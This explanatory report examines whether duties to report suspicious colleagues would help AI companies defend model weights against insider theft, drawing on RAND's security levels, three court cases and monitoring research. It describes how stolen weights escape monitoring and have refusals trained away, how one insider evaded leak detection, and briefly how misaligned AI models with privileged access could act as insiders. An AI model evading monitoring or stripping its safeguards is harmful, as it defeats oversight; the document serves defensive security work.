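# Duties to report suspicious colleagues as a defence against theft of frontier AI model weights

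## What is a duty to report colleagues, and what would it protect at an AI company?

A duty to report colleagues requires staff to tell their organisation about specified behaviour by the people they work with, and penalises those who don't. Security agencies have long placed such duties on their employees, sometimes requiring them to report on slight grounds. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, similarly worry that an employee with the right access could copy a model and pass it to a state, a competitor or the public. How much a reporting duty would help depends on how such a theft would happen and what colleagues could notice beforehand.

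### Model weights and the people who can reach them

Model weights are the very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. They determine how the model behaves, and whoever has them can run the model or alter it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, introduced much of the vocabulary used for protecting them. The study focused on weights because they are the product of everything expensive about developing a model, including the computing power, data and research. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (fragments of words) once a model exists. Newer models have overtaken both, but weights remain tempting to steal because a thief pays only to run the model, not to train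 it.

In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, describes what changes after a theft. A company normally monitors how customers use its model and trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who runs a stolen copy on their own machines escapes the monitoring and can remove the refusals with further training. The company also can't recall the file, which the thief can copy freely. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Timing is therefore critical for a reporting duty, because a report that leads to an arrest a year after the theft may deter others but can't recover the weights.

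Most computer security is designed to stop outsiders. An outsider has to find a software flaw or steal a password, move through the company's network without setting off an alarm, and then get a file of perhaps several terabytes out of it. An employee with authorised access can skip most of these steps. RAND pointed out that many ordinary research tools, including popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, give the user full access to the weights.

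Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a simple calculation. Suppose that 50 employees can read the weights, and that the company is 98% sure each one won't leak them. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. With 20 employees, the chance of a leak is about one third. The 98% is an illustration, not a measured rate, and the calculation treats each person's loyalty as independent of everyone else's. Malicious insiders may be far rarer than the example assumes. The calculation still shows why a company cannot rely on trust alone once more than a handful of people have access.

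### RAND's security levels

RAND built its framework from published sources and interviews with 32 experts, only two of whom specialised in insider threats. The study lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to reach and remove the weights, in nine categories ranging from unpatched software to military takeover. One category, human intelligence, covers bribery, extortion and placing trained candidates in jobs. RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and defined five cumulative security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which should stop the corresponding class.

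| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main personnel measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Regular training, with guidelines for reporting suspicious activity |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Insider-threat programme; background checks for all staff; six-monthly screening of staff with sensitive access; training to report suspicious activity; a channel for reporting security risks; caps on access |
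| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Instructions on whom to tell about suspected illegitimate access; a two-tier insider-threat programme; occasional integrity tests |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection of key staff against threats and extortion; nobody alone with the system |

RAND left insiders out of the threat model for SL2, though it warned that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is therefore the first level that addresses them. It introduces an insider-threat programme, meaning the staff, rules and monitoring that an organisation uses to prevent, detect and respond to harm by insiders. At SL4, everyone with access to internal resources comes under measures modelled on US government policy for classified information. People with direct access to the weights come under stricter measures, modelled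 on the US military's scheme for checking the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons. RAND also wanted staff at SL4 to know of somewhere outside the company to report to, such as the FBI, in case the suspect is a senior official.

The experts thought recruiting or pressuring staff would often work. Against a company with only basic security, they gave bribery or extortion a 60–80% chance of success for the class of attackers that includes criminal syndicates and insiders, and a chance above 80% for the most capable states. These are rounded judgements about the most able attacker in each class, and opinions on human intelligence operations varied widely, so the figures reflect the experts' concern more than how often this happens.

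None of this amounts to a duty to report colleagues. RAND recommended training, a reporting channel and a promise that somebody will investigate, but no penalty for silence. In the press release for the study, RAND (2024) said that companies should not read the benchmarks as requirements or as part of a compliance regime. RAND also relied mainly on other defences against insiders. The components it called critical or foundational at SL3 were fewer people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, and several layers of defence. For example, it suggested that at most 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and that one type of research interface should release less data in a year than 1% of the weights' size. Colleagues' reports would matter most where such controls are missing or where an insider has found a way round them. The experts disagreed sharply about how far companies could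 cut access without crippling their research, so these controls may not always be in place.

### Secrets that people carry in their heads

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Drawing on 20 experts, it identified 44 attack vectors and defined a parallel set of insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). Weights exist as files, but an insight may be in code, in a document and in several researchers' memories at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noted that some insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Limiting how much data leaves a server does not prevent such leaks. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only what their own work needs.

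When technical controls are weaker, security depends more on personnel measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues placed whistleblower reporting and protection at ISL2, screening of new hires and software that flags unusual user behaviour at ISL3, requirements to report relationships at ISL4, and government-style clearances at ISL5. The workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. This strengthens the case for some form of reporting by colleagues, since a conversation at a conference leaves no log and another person present may be the only witness. It also increases the harm such reporting could do, because researchers constantly talk about their work and a rule that treats loose talk as suspicious would cover a great deal of innocent behaviour. The experts already found the effect of high security on collaboration and culture highly controversial,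 even without a duty of this kind.

### Malicious, coerced and careless insiders

In the strict sense, an insider is a person who uses access an organisation has given them to harm it, whether for a state, a competitor, money or a cause. Official US definitions are broader, and those collected in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) include harm that people do unwittingly or through carelessness. Pistillo and colleagues would also count AI models with privileged access as insiders, but the duties discussed here concern people.

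A malicious insider intends to steal the material. RAND described employees who act for money, revenge or ideology, and candidates whom a state has trained before they apply. It added that a recruiter need not admit to working for a foreign government and can pose as whoever the employee would most like to help. For instance, the recruiter might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the stolen material will slow it down.

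A coerced insider acts under threat. A recruiter may threaten the employee's family, or ask for one small improper favour and then threaten to expose it unless the employee does more. A careless insider intends no harm, but might plug in a USB stick found in the car park, or leave a copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine and forget about it. RAND attributed a large portion of insider risk to people without malicious intent. Some cases fall in between, such as an employee who accepts money to try out a "demo product" without knowing what it does.

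These people look different to their colleagues. Carelessness tends to happen in the open, and a rule requiring staff to report visible breaches of policy would catch much of it. Someone under threat may show only distress, which has many ordinary causes. That person also has the most to gain from coming forward early, and is presumably more likely to do so if they expect help rather than dismissal. A well-prepared plant may show no signs at all, in which case a duty to report would not help much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conceded that detecting planted operatives remains difficult even with the measures of ISL4.

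### The four features of a reporting duty

Reporting duties differ along four lines:

- who the rule binds, which might be all staff, only those with access to the weights, or managers and contractors as well;
- what they must report, from a colleague's finances or foreign contacts to specific breaches of security rules;
- how strong the grounds must be before the duty applies, which is the reporting threshold;
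- what silence costs, from a reprimand to dismissal, loss of a security clearance or, where the law is involved, prosecution.

Most of the argument is about the threshold for reporting, and three example rules show the range. Under the lowest threshold, staff must report any doubt about a colleague. Under the middle one, they must report behaviours on a list. Under the highest, they must report only violations they have observed themselves.

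Suppose that an engineer buys a car that seems well beyond their salary, starts working alone at night, and one evening copies restricted files to a personal drive. Under the first rule, a colleague who wonders about the car must report it. Under the second, the colleague must report the car if the list includes unexplained wealth. If the list names only a few acts closely tied to theft or espionage, the colleague can ignore the car and the late nights but must report the copying, perhaps even on good second-hand information. Under the third rule, only someone who saw the engineer copy the files has a duty to report. A list-based rule can therefore create either a low-threshold duty, which applies to slight or ambiguous signs, or a narrow duty, which covers a short set of specific acts, depending on what it lists.

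The effect of a duty to report depends on both its threshold and the penalty for staying silent. An employer can often prove that someone saw a colleague break a rule and didn't report it, but it is much harder to prove that someone had a suspicion. A duty to report mere suspicions is therefore hard to enforce evenly, and if the penalty is severe, cautious employees are safest reporting almost everything. If the penalty is trivial, the same duty works more like encouragement.

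### Two opposing claims

Supporters of a low threshold for reporting point out that no single colleague sees all the warning signs. A manager notices an engineer's late nights, a friend hears about the engineer's money, and someone on another team remembers odd questions about a system the engineer doesn't work on. Each observation has an innocent explanation, and each observer lets it go out of fairness or friendship. Only an office that receives all three can see that they concern the same person. Supporters argue that if colleagues report only on strong grounds, the office misses the evidence that would have revealed the thief in time, because strong grounds may appear only after the weights are gone.

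There is some evidence that people notice warning signs. RAND cited a US Department of Defense study which found that, in almost 40% of cases that ended in an employee's conviction for taking material, people had noticed concerning behaviour or a change in behaviour before the arrest. The figure doesn't show whether a prompt report would have stopped the theft. Because it covers only guilty employees, employers can't use it to estimate how many honest staff also worry their colleagues. In the other 60% or so of cases, the figure suggests that nobody noticed anything they could have reported.

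The opposing claim is that lowering the threshold would bring in many more reports about honest staff, who vastly outnumber thieves and also buy cars, work at night and go through bad months. The number of investigators would stay the same, so a report about a real thief would wait in a queue, or an overworked investigator would close it because it looked like the last fifty. The objection is also that staff who know their colleagues must pass on any doubt will stop mentioning debts, a divorce, relatives abroad or a strange approach from a recruiter. The company would lose warning signs that it used to get without effort, and an employee under threat would lose the people they might have told.

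The two claims are compatible up to a point. Pooling reports can work in principle but fail in practice if nobody has time to compare them. It also adds less than it seems to when the reports are not independent, since three colleagues who repeat one rumour have supplied only one observation. A company could meet part of the objection by paying for more investigators to clear the backlog, but the worry about hiding would remain, because investigators cannot recover a sign that staff have learned to conceal.

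## How has insider theft at AI companies been detected so far?

Court filings describe three cases at AI companies in enough detail to show how each suspect was detected: Linwei Ding at Google, Xuechen Li at xAI and Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI. A jury convicted Ding. The account of Li comes from his former employer's lawsuit, and Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to a charge of eavesdropping.

In these three cases, Ding took documents about the machines Google uses to train its models, xAI accused Li of taking confidential files, and prosecutors accuse Alfozan of secretly recording meetings. None is a proven theft of frontier model weights, but the cases are still relevant to reporting duties because an employee trying to steal weights would work among similar colleagues and under similar monitoring.

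Weights have leaked by other routes. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, then said it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer. Both leaks came to light because the leaker published the file. A thief who meant to use the weights in private would not publish them, so the number of public leaks is a poor guide to the number of thefts.

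### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for its supercomputing data centres. The US Justice Department announced his arrest in March 2024 and accused him of moving trade secrets from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with AI companies in China. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files, which covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one machine. On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

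The uploads began in May 2022 and continued for about a year without anyone stopping them. According to the indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded these to his own cloud storage account. Prosecutors said this helped him evade immediate detection. Leak-prevention software often recognises a protected file by its name, label or digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Text pasted into a new note has a new name, no label and a different fingerprint.

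Google first caught an upload in December 2023, when Ding sent more files to a second personal account while he was in China. A company investigator questioned him. Ding said he had wanted a record of his own work, signed a statement that he had deleted the files, and did not mention the earlier uploads. He resigned later that month. Google then learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese AI start-up, and only then cut off his access and searched his past network activity. The search found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, which had begun about nineteen months earlier.

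Monitoring produced the first alert, but in response Google only talked to Ding and had him sign a document. Google changed its view of him after learning a fact from outside its computer systems, and the indictment does not identify who passed it on. Most of the evidence was already in the logs, but Google had had no reason to look for it.

Security footage from December 2023 showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building, which made it appear that Ding was at work in the United States. That employee knew Ding was absent and that the door records would show otherwise, but may have thought of it as a favour to someone extending a holiday. A narrow duty to report badge misuse would have covered the act without requiring anyone to judge Ding's loyalty. However, the employee best placed to report it had taken part in the misuse, and could not report Ding without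 confessing.

Ding's other behaviour was easier to explain innocently. He spent about five months in China from October 2022. During that time, according to the indictment, he joined investor meetings for a start-up that had offered him a senior post. His managers could see the long absence, but many engineers with family abroad take long trips. The second job would have been much stronger evidence, and a colleague who followed Chinese technology start-ups might have come across it.

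### Xuechen Li at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued Li in August 2025. He had joined early the previous year and worked on Grok. In its complaint, xAI alleged that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage system. By then, it said, he had sold about $7 million of xAI shares and accepted a job at OpenAI. He resigned three days after the alleged copying. The company also accused him of renaming and compressing files and deleting records to hide what he had done.

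xAI said it discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software that watches for data leaving its machines. By its account, Li then admitted taking files, both in a meeting and in a handwritten statement. In early September a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. An order of that kind preserves the position while a case goes on and does not settle who is right.

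If the allegation is true, Li took the files in a single day, and the company noticed 17 days later. Detection was much faster than in Ding's case, but 17 days would be ample time to copy stolen weights to other machines and begin using them. An automatic block on the transfer would have helped more than a prompt review afterwards.

Colleagues probably could not have helped much with detection. Copying files to a personal drive is silent and can be quick. Colleagues might have known about the share sale or the job offer, but employees of AI companies often sell shares and move to competitors. A duty to report either would mostly produce reports about people changing jobs. The company learns of resignations anyway, and can check the recent transfers of every departing employee with access to sensitive files, whether or not a colleague suspects them.

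### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. On 30 September 2026, its security team found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. The room was used for leadership meetings and government briefings, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026). The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing the *Financial Times*, said in *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* that a routine check had turned up the recorder. Neither outlet mentions a tip from a colleague. By these accounts, the investigation of the logs and the identification of a suspect followed the physical search.

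OpenAI said it used its own AI models to work out what the recorder was and who had planted it. The room had no camera at the time, but footage from elsewhere in the office placed Alfozan near the room on nearly a dozen occasions in September, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, and he had no authority to use it. The company added a camera, which the FBI says later recorded him entering and checking behind the television. On 5 October security staff opened an unattended bag elsewhere in the office and found his wallet, identification and a second recorder, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). Federal agents arrested him four days later.

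#### How long the recording lasted

Prosecutors said in a court memorandum that the recorder was planted on 28 September, according to the CBS News report *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. If so, the security team found it within two days. OpenAI's investigators recovered no files from the recorder's memory card.

Files on Alfozan's computer suggest a much longer operation. In a November filing, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on it, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September. Many recordings had AI-generated transcripts, and Alfozan had apparently sorted the files by date and subject and uploaded some to Dropbox, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Antena 3 reported more than 160 hours of recordings in total, including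 at least one meeting with representatives of a foreign government.

Antena 3 also attributed these recordings to the device behind the television, which is hard to reconcile with the empty card and the planting date. If the prosecutors are right about both, most of the September audio must have come from another recorder or from an earlier placement of this one. In that case, recording went on for weeks before anyone noticed, and the quick discovery on 30 September applied only to the last few days of it. Prosecutors also described notes suggesting that Alfozan meant to collect the devices before he left the company. If he had done so in time, a later search of the room would have found nothing.

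#### What the prosecution has and has not alleged

The indictment of 27 October charges Alfozan with intercepting oral communications. Tom's Hardware noted in *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) that it doesn't charge him with economic espionage or theft of trade secrets. OpenAI has said it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

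The prosecutors' statements about the rest have varied. In October they wrote that he might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reported that in mid-November they said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. It also reported that a week later, one of them told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer.

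Alfozan's lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. According to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, they also gave innocent explanations for details that had looked incriminating. They told the court that his family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia because he was about to start parental leave and his wife had to leave the country by 12 October under immigration rules. The lawyers also said that electronic devices found at his home monitored the heating, the water and the cat's litter box.

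On 24 November, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. Tse remarked that there was "no spy story" before the court at that point. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and it set a hearing for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

#### What Alfozan's colleagues could have noticed

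The most useful sign was the engineer's presence around a room he had no reason to be in. An executive's assistant who kept seeing him there could have reported it without knowing anything else about him. Even a narrow duty to report could cover entering a restricted room, though not walking past one. The cameras recorded his visits, but footage gives a warning only if somebody watches it or software checks it against a list of authorised people.

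Prosecutors say that Alfozan also asked an internal productivity tool about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. Antena 3 identified the tool as OpenAI's Codex and reported that he used it to look for details of the company's meetings with Saudi officials. Colleagues would not normally see such queries. Prosecutors say he also used his wife's chatbot account to learn how to build the recorder and encrypt its contents, which colleagues would have been even less likely to notice.

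His connections to Saudi Arabia, by contrast, were hardly hidden. He had said on a podcast that he wanted to return there eventually, and he hosted a round table in San Francisco that a Saudi minister attended. His lawyers said he had made 20 round trips to the country in five years. Under a duty with a low threshold, a colleague might have felt obliged to report these ties, but an honest engineer who hoped to go home could be expected to have them too. Unexplained wealth would have been even less useful as a warning sign. According to CBS News, OpenAI paid him $385,000 a year and gave him $2.2 million in shares when he joined, so colleagues would have had no reason to question an expensive car.

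The case gives some support for pooling weak signs. An office that knew about both the visits to the corridor and the searches for meetings with Saudi officials would have had good reason to inspect the room earlier. But the visits alone would have justified an inspection, and they are far stronger evidence of the alleged conduct than his nationality or friendships.

### How monitoring software turns logs into alerts

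Software that companies use to watch for insiders generally works in four steps. It starts with access logs, which record who opened which file, when and from which machine, and how much data they then moved. Badge readers, email servers and remote-login systems add their own records. Logs can only help with events that are recorded, so the first task is to make sure that every route to the sensitive files is logged.

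The software next builds a model of normal behaviour. It might work out how much data each employee usually copies in a day, which folders they open and when they work. It can compare an employee's current activity with their own past activity or with that of people in similar jobs. The comparison with colleagues matters because newcomers have no past activity to compare with, and because theft will look normal for someone who has been stealing steadily since their first week.

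It then gives each new day of activity an anomaly score, which measures how far the day departs from the model. In the simplest version, the score for one measurement is

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is today's value, μ is the usual average and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the value normally varies. Suppose that an engineer copies 4 GB on an average day, with a standard deviation of 2 GB. A day on which she copies 24 GB scores (24 − 4) / 2 = 10, which is extremely unusual. For a teammate who averages 20 GB and varies by 4 GB, the same 24 GB scores only 1. Real systems combine many such measurements, and some use machine learning to find odd combinations, such as a moderate download from an unfamiliar folder late at night.

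Finally, the software raises an alert when the score passes a threshold, and an analyst decides what to do. The analyst may find that the engineer was moving data for a new project, or may ask the engineer's manager. A lower threshold catches smaller departures from normal behaviour but also flags more people who have ordinary reasons for them. Companies face much the same trade-off when they decide how suspicious behaviour must be before colleagues have to report it.

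A patient thief can evade the method by staying close to their own average. Copying an extra 1 GB a day would raise the engineer's score by only 0.5 but would remove 365 GB over a year, which is far more than design documents require, though perhaps not enough for a full set of weights. The method can also flag innocent employees, because unusual work is common at a research company. People change projects, rush to meet deadlines and run new kinds of experiments.

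### How well the software performs in tests

The best evidence comes from tests on real employees, which are hard to arrange because companies seldom share detailed records of what their staff do. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) used monitoring data from a company with about 5,500 computer users, who generated around 5.5 million recorded actions a day. A separate team inserted made-up episodes of insider activity into the data, and the researchers tried to find them using a range of detection methods and more than 100 measurements of behaviour.

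The software scored each user-day (one person's activity on one day). At its best, it ranked a randomly chosen malicious user-day above a randomly chosen innocent one 97.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guesswork. Among the 50 user-days it ranked as most suspicious, malicious ones were up to 65 times as common as in the data as a whole.

These figures show that monitoring can give analysts a much better place to start than chance, but they are not detection rates. The second is also less impressive than it sounds, because if one user-day in every 1,000 were malicious, a list of 50 that did 65 times better than chance would contain about three malicious days and 47 innocent ones. Both figures are the best results among many methods, and a company would not know in advance which method would do best against its own insider. The study's great strength is that it used real innocent behaviour,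 but security experts invented the attacks, and a real thief may behave differently.

Much of the later research uses synthetic data for the innocent staff as well. The most common source is a dataset from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division that simulates the logins, emails, web visits and file copying of a fictional company's employees. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM with Explicit and Implicit Graph Representations* (Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues, 2025) tests a new method on two versions of this dataset. The method links related activities into a network and then examines how behaviour changes over time.

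On the first version, the software detected 100% of the malicious activity and wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent activity. The second version is harder because it simulates 4,000 employees, only five of whom are malicious. On that version, detection fell to about 80% and the false-alarm rate rose to 15%. At a company where nearly everyone is honest, even a 5% false-alarm rate would mean that most alerts concerned innocent people.

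The drop between the two versions matters more than either result. The false-alarm rate tripled even though both versions come from the same institution and simulate similar office work. An AI laboratory presumably differs from a simulated office more than the two versions differ from each other. A simulation's designers decide what counts as ordinary behaviour, and they are unlikely to think of every odd thing a researcher might do the night before a deadline. A company would need to test any such system on its own staff, with planted episodes like those of Senator and colleagues, before relying on its published accuracy.

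### Controls that depend less on suspicion

Monitoring and reporting require someone to identify the disloyal employee. Other controls make theft harder for everybody, so the company doesn't need to know whom to suspect. The simplest is to give fewer people access to the weights. This also improves monitoring, because analysts can watch 20 people more closely than 2,000, and any access by someone outside the group is suspicious in itself.

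Two-person approval goes further by requiring a second authorised person to check and approve a request before an employee can copy or open the weights. The system logs both names. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among its controls when it announced tighter security in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

Extending Nevo's illustration shows the benefit. With 20 authorised people, the chance that at least one would leak the weights was about one in three, but the chance that at least two would is only about 6%. Those two would also have to find each other, and sounding out a colleague about a theft is dangerous. The 6% figure would be too low if a state had placed two agents in the same team.

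The weak point of two-person approval is usually the second person's attention. Someone who receives 30 requests a day will start approving them without reading, particularly when they come from a trusted friend with a deadline. A thief can also describe a malicious copy as a routine backup. An administrator who can switch the approval system off can bypass it, unless switching it off also requires two people. But two-person approval has a social advantage over a duty to report, because the procedure requires asking everyone why they need the weights, so the question isn't an accusation.

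Limits on outgoing data take advantage of the size of the weights. If a model's weights occupy 1,000 GB and the secure computers holding them can send out only 1 GB a day, removing the whole file would take 1,000 days, or nearly three years. A thief could shorten this by compressing the weights or using several routes out, but would still have to stay unnoticed for far longer than someone with an unrestricted connection. In the same announcement, Anthropic described early versions of such limits and said it expected to tighten them over time.

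The limit has to cover every route by which the weights could leave. It fails if an employee can remove a disk from a data centre, or if another system that holds a copy of the weights has a faster connection. Researchers also have legitimate reasons to move large amounts of data, and any exception a company grants them could be used to steal the weights.

More seriously, limits on data volume protect only large files. At a typical bit rate for compressed speech, 160 hours of audio would take up roughly 2 GB, about one five-hundredth of the size of the weights in the example. Ding's documents would also have fit within such limits. A recorder plugged into a television doesn't send anything through the secure computers. Colleagues who notice something wrong therefore matter more for protecting secrets like these than for protecting weights.

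### What logs miss and what colleagues miss

Ding's badge record is the clearest example of a misleading log. The door system recorded a normal arrival, and an analyst checking the entry would have found nothing wrong, but the person who scanned the badge knew Ding wasn't there. Colleagues may also notice someone photographing a screen, asking for details they don't need or taking an interest in a room they can't use. They may be the first to hear about an approach from a recruiter or a threat to someone's family, especially if the person involved trusts them enough to ask for advice.

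Logs are better than colleagues at detecting most copying. Attentive colleagues would not have noticed Ding pasting text into a note, because it looks like ordinary work, and they can't watch someone who works remotely or at three in the morning. Logs are also better at recording small acts repeated over a long period, and they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the person. They show that a file moved, but often not why.

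The three cases are also a biased sample, because insiders who left no trace in a log and aroused no suspicion do not appear in court filings. The cases therefore can't show what proportion of thefts either method catches. None of the published accounts credits a colleague's report with starting an investigation, but this doesn't show that colleagues had no useful information. A company might keep the source of a tip confidential, and it is unclear how many of these employees' colleagues had noticed anything or knew where to report it.

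Reports and logs are most useful when investigators can check one against the other. If a colleague reports that an engineer has been using someone else's badge, the company has a reason to compare door records with camera footage and the location of the engineer's laptop. If the records match, it can drop the matter without confronting anyone. Otherwise, it has evidence beyond the colleague's word. Google had most of the records it needed well before December 2023, and a report about the badge that month would have given it a reason to search them.

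## How did security agencies come to require staff to report one another?

US security clearance holders must now report a cleared colleague who abuses alcohol, has unexplained wealth, or does anything else that raises doubts about their reliability. This duty developed over about seventy years. In the 1940s, investigators asked people for their suspicions about federal employees, but no general rule required anyone to volunteer them. Later, usually after a spy, a leak or an attack had embarrassed the government, officials told clearance holders that they were expected to report their suspicions, and eventually that they had to.

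### The loyalty programmes of 1947 and 1953

President Harry Truman began screening the loyalty of the whole federal civilian workforce in March 1947. According to an EBSCO reference article, his administration by most accounts didn't consider Communist subversion a major problem but felt political pressure to respond to it. Truman had appointed a temporary commission on the subject in November 1946, and the attorney general and the FBI pushed it to recommend a strict programme. The resulting programme affected more than two million employees, according to the encyclopedia entry *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)*.

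Truman's *Executive Order 9835* required a loyalty investigation of everyone entering the civilian service. Investigators searched FBI, police and congressional files and could contact an applicant's schools, former employers and references. The FBI also checked the names of existing staff against its records. A department could dismiss an employee if the evidence as a whole gave "reasonable grounds" for believing the person was disloyal.

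Much of that evidence came from people whom the accused could not identify. An investigative agency could withhold "the names of confidential informants" even from the department that employed the accused. The agency had to state in writing that secrecy was essential, and give the department enough information about the informants to judge what they had said. The employee could have a hearing, a lawyer and witnesses, but was told only as much about the charges as the department thought security allowed. In a memorandum the following year, the White House (1948) ordered officials to keep loyalty files strictly confidential, both to protect sources and to protect staff from "unfounded or disproved allegations". These aims conflict, because the secrecy that keeps a false accusation from spreading also prevents the accused from finding out who made it and why.

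The order made department heads responsible for removing disloyal staff. It did not require employees to report one another, though a typist who thought her supervisor was a Communist could tell the FBI.

It then became easier to dismiss employees. In 1951 Truman amended the standard through *Executive Order 10241*, making a reasonable doubt about someone's loyalty enough for dismissal. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower replaced the whole programme with *Executive Order 10450*, which required that employing a person be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", a phrase that later rules on reporting colleagues reused. A loyal employee could still fail this test. The order directed investigators to look for unreliability, dishonesty, habitual heavy drinking, drug addiction, illness that might impair judgement, and anything that exposed a person to coercion. It also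 listed "sexual perversion", which agencies used as grounds to dismiss gay employees.

Eisenhower's order required any department that received information suggesting an employee might fail the test to forward it to the department that employed them. But individual staff still had no obligation to report a colleague.

### The engineer who could not question his accusers

William Greene joined Engineering and Research Corporation as a junior engineer and rose to general manager. The company built flight simulators and rocket launchers for the US Navy. In 1951 a military board revoked his security clearances. The board had information that between 1943 and 1947 he had associated with Communists, visited officials at the Russian embassy and attended a dinner given by an alleged Communist front.

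At a hearing in January 1952, Greene explained that the suspect friends were his former wife's and that he had gone to embassies to sell the company's products. Senior executives, whose own clearances nobody had questioned, supported his account of the embassy visits. The hearing board cleared him for secret work. In April 1953 the Secretary of the Navy reviewed largely the same information and barred him again, this time without a hearing. The company dismissed him because it had no other work for a general manager who couldn't enter its plants. His pay fell from $18,000 a year to about $4,400 as an architectural draftsman.

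That information included statements from Greene's friends. One man, who described himself as very close to Greene, told investigators that Greene had talked of reading a great deal of pro-Communist literature, but said he didn't think Greene was a Communist. Greene could not question him, and the officials deciding the case had not met him, because they normally worked from an investigator's summary. A Defense Department official conceded to a Senate subcommittee in 1955 that such reports might contain third-hand or fourth-hand hearsay.

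Greene sued and won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when the government seriously injures someone on the basis of disputed facts, it must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it to be untrue. He thought this particularly important for testimony, because a witness may misremember or act out of "malice, vindictiveness, intolerance, prejudice, or jealousy".

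The U.S. Supreme Court's holding was much narrower than this language. The Court decided only that neither the president nor Congress had authorised the Defense Department to take away people's livelihoods without letting them confront their accusers. It left open whether the Constitution would allow such a programme if either did authorise it. Eisenhower responded in 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which gave contractors' employees a general right to cross-examine witnesses against them but made exceptions, including one for certain confidential informants. The case made it harder for officials to act on an unnamed person's word, but it did not limit the collection of such reports.

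### From an expectation to a requirement

The US Army imposed a personal duty to report well before presidents did. Its counterintelligence rules, long known as SAEDA (for "subversion and espionage directed against the army"), now form Army Regulation 381-12. They require soldiers and the army's civilian employees to report suspected espionage, approaches by foreign agents and many warning signs, including unexplained wealth, attempts to get information that a person's job doesn't require, and unusual working hours. Reports normally go to counterintelligence agents within 24 hours, and the person reporting must not investigate. Soldiers who fail to report can be punished under military law, which no private employer can do to its staff.

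The first government-wide instruction to clearance holders to report colleagues followed the 1994 arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had sold secrets to Moscow for almost nine years. Congress told the president to set uniform rules for access to classified information. The stated aim of *Executive Order 12968* (Clinton, 1995) was to protect this information consistently and efficiently while treating the people who handle it fairly.

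The 1995 order required clearance holders to report violations of security rules and anyone who sought unauthorised access to secrets. On weaker grounds, such as information that raised doubts about a colleague's continued eligibility for access, they were only "encouraged and expected" to report. For example, an employee who had seen a colleague take a classified file home had to report it. An employee who only wondered how that colleague had paid for a boat was expected to mention it, but the order set no specific penalty for failing to.

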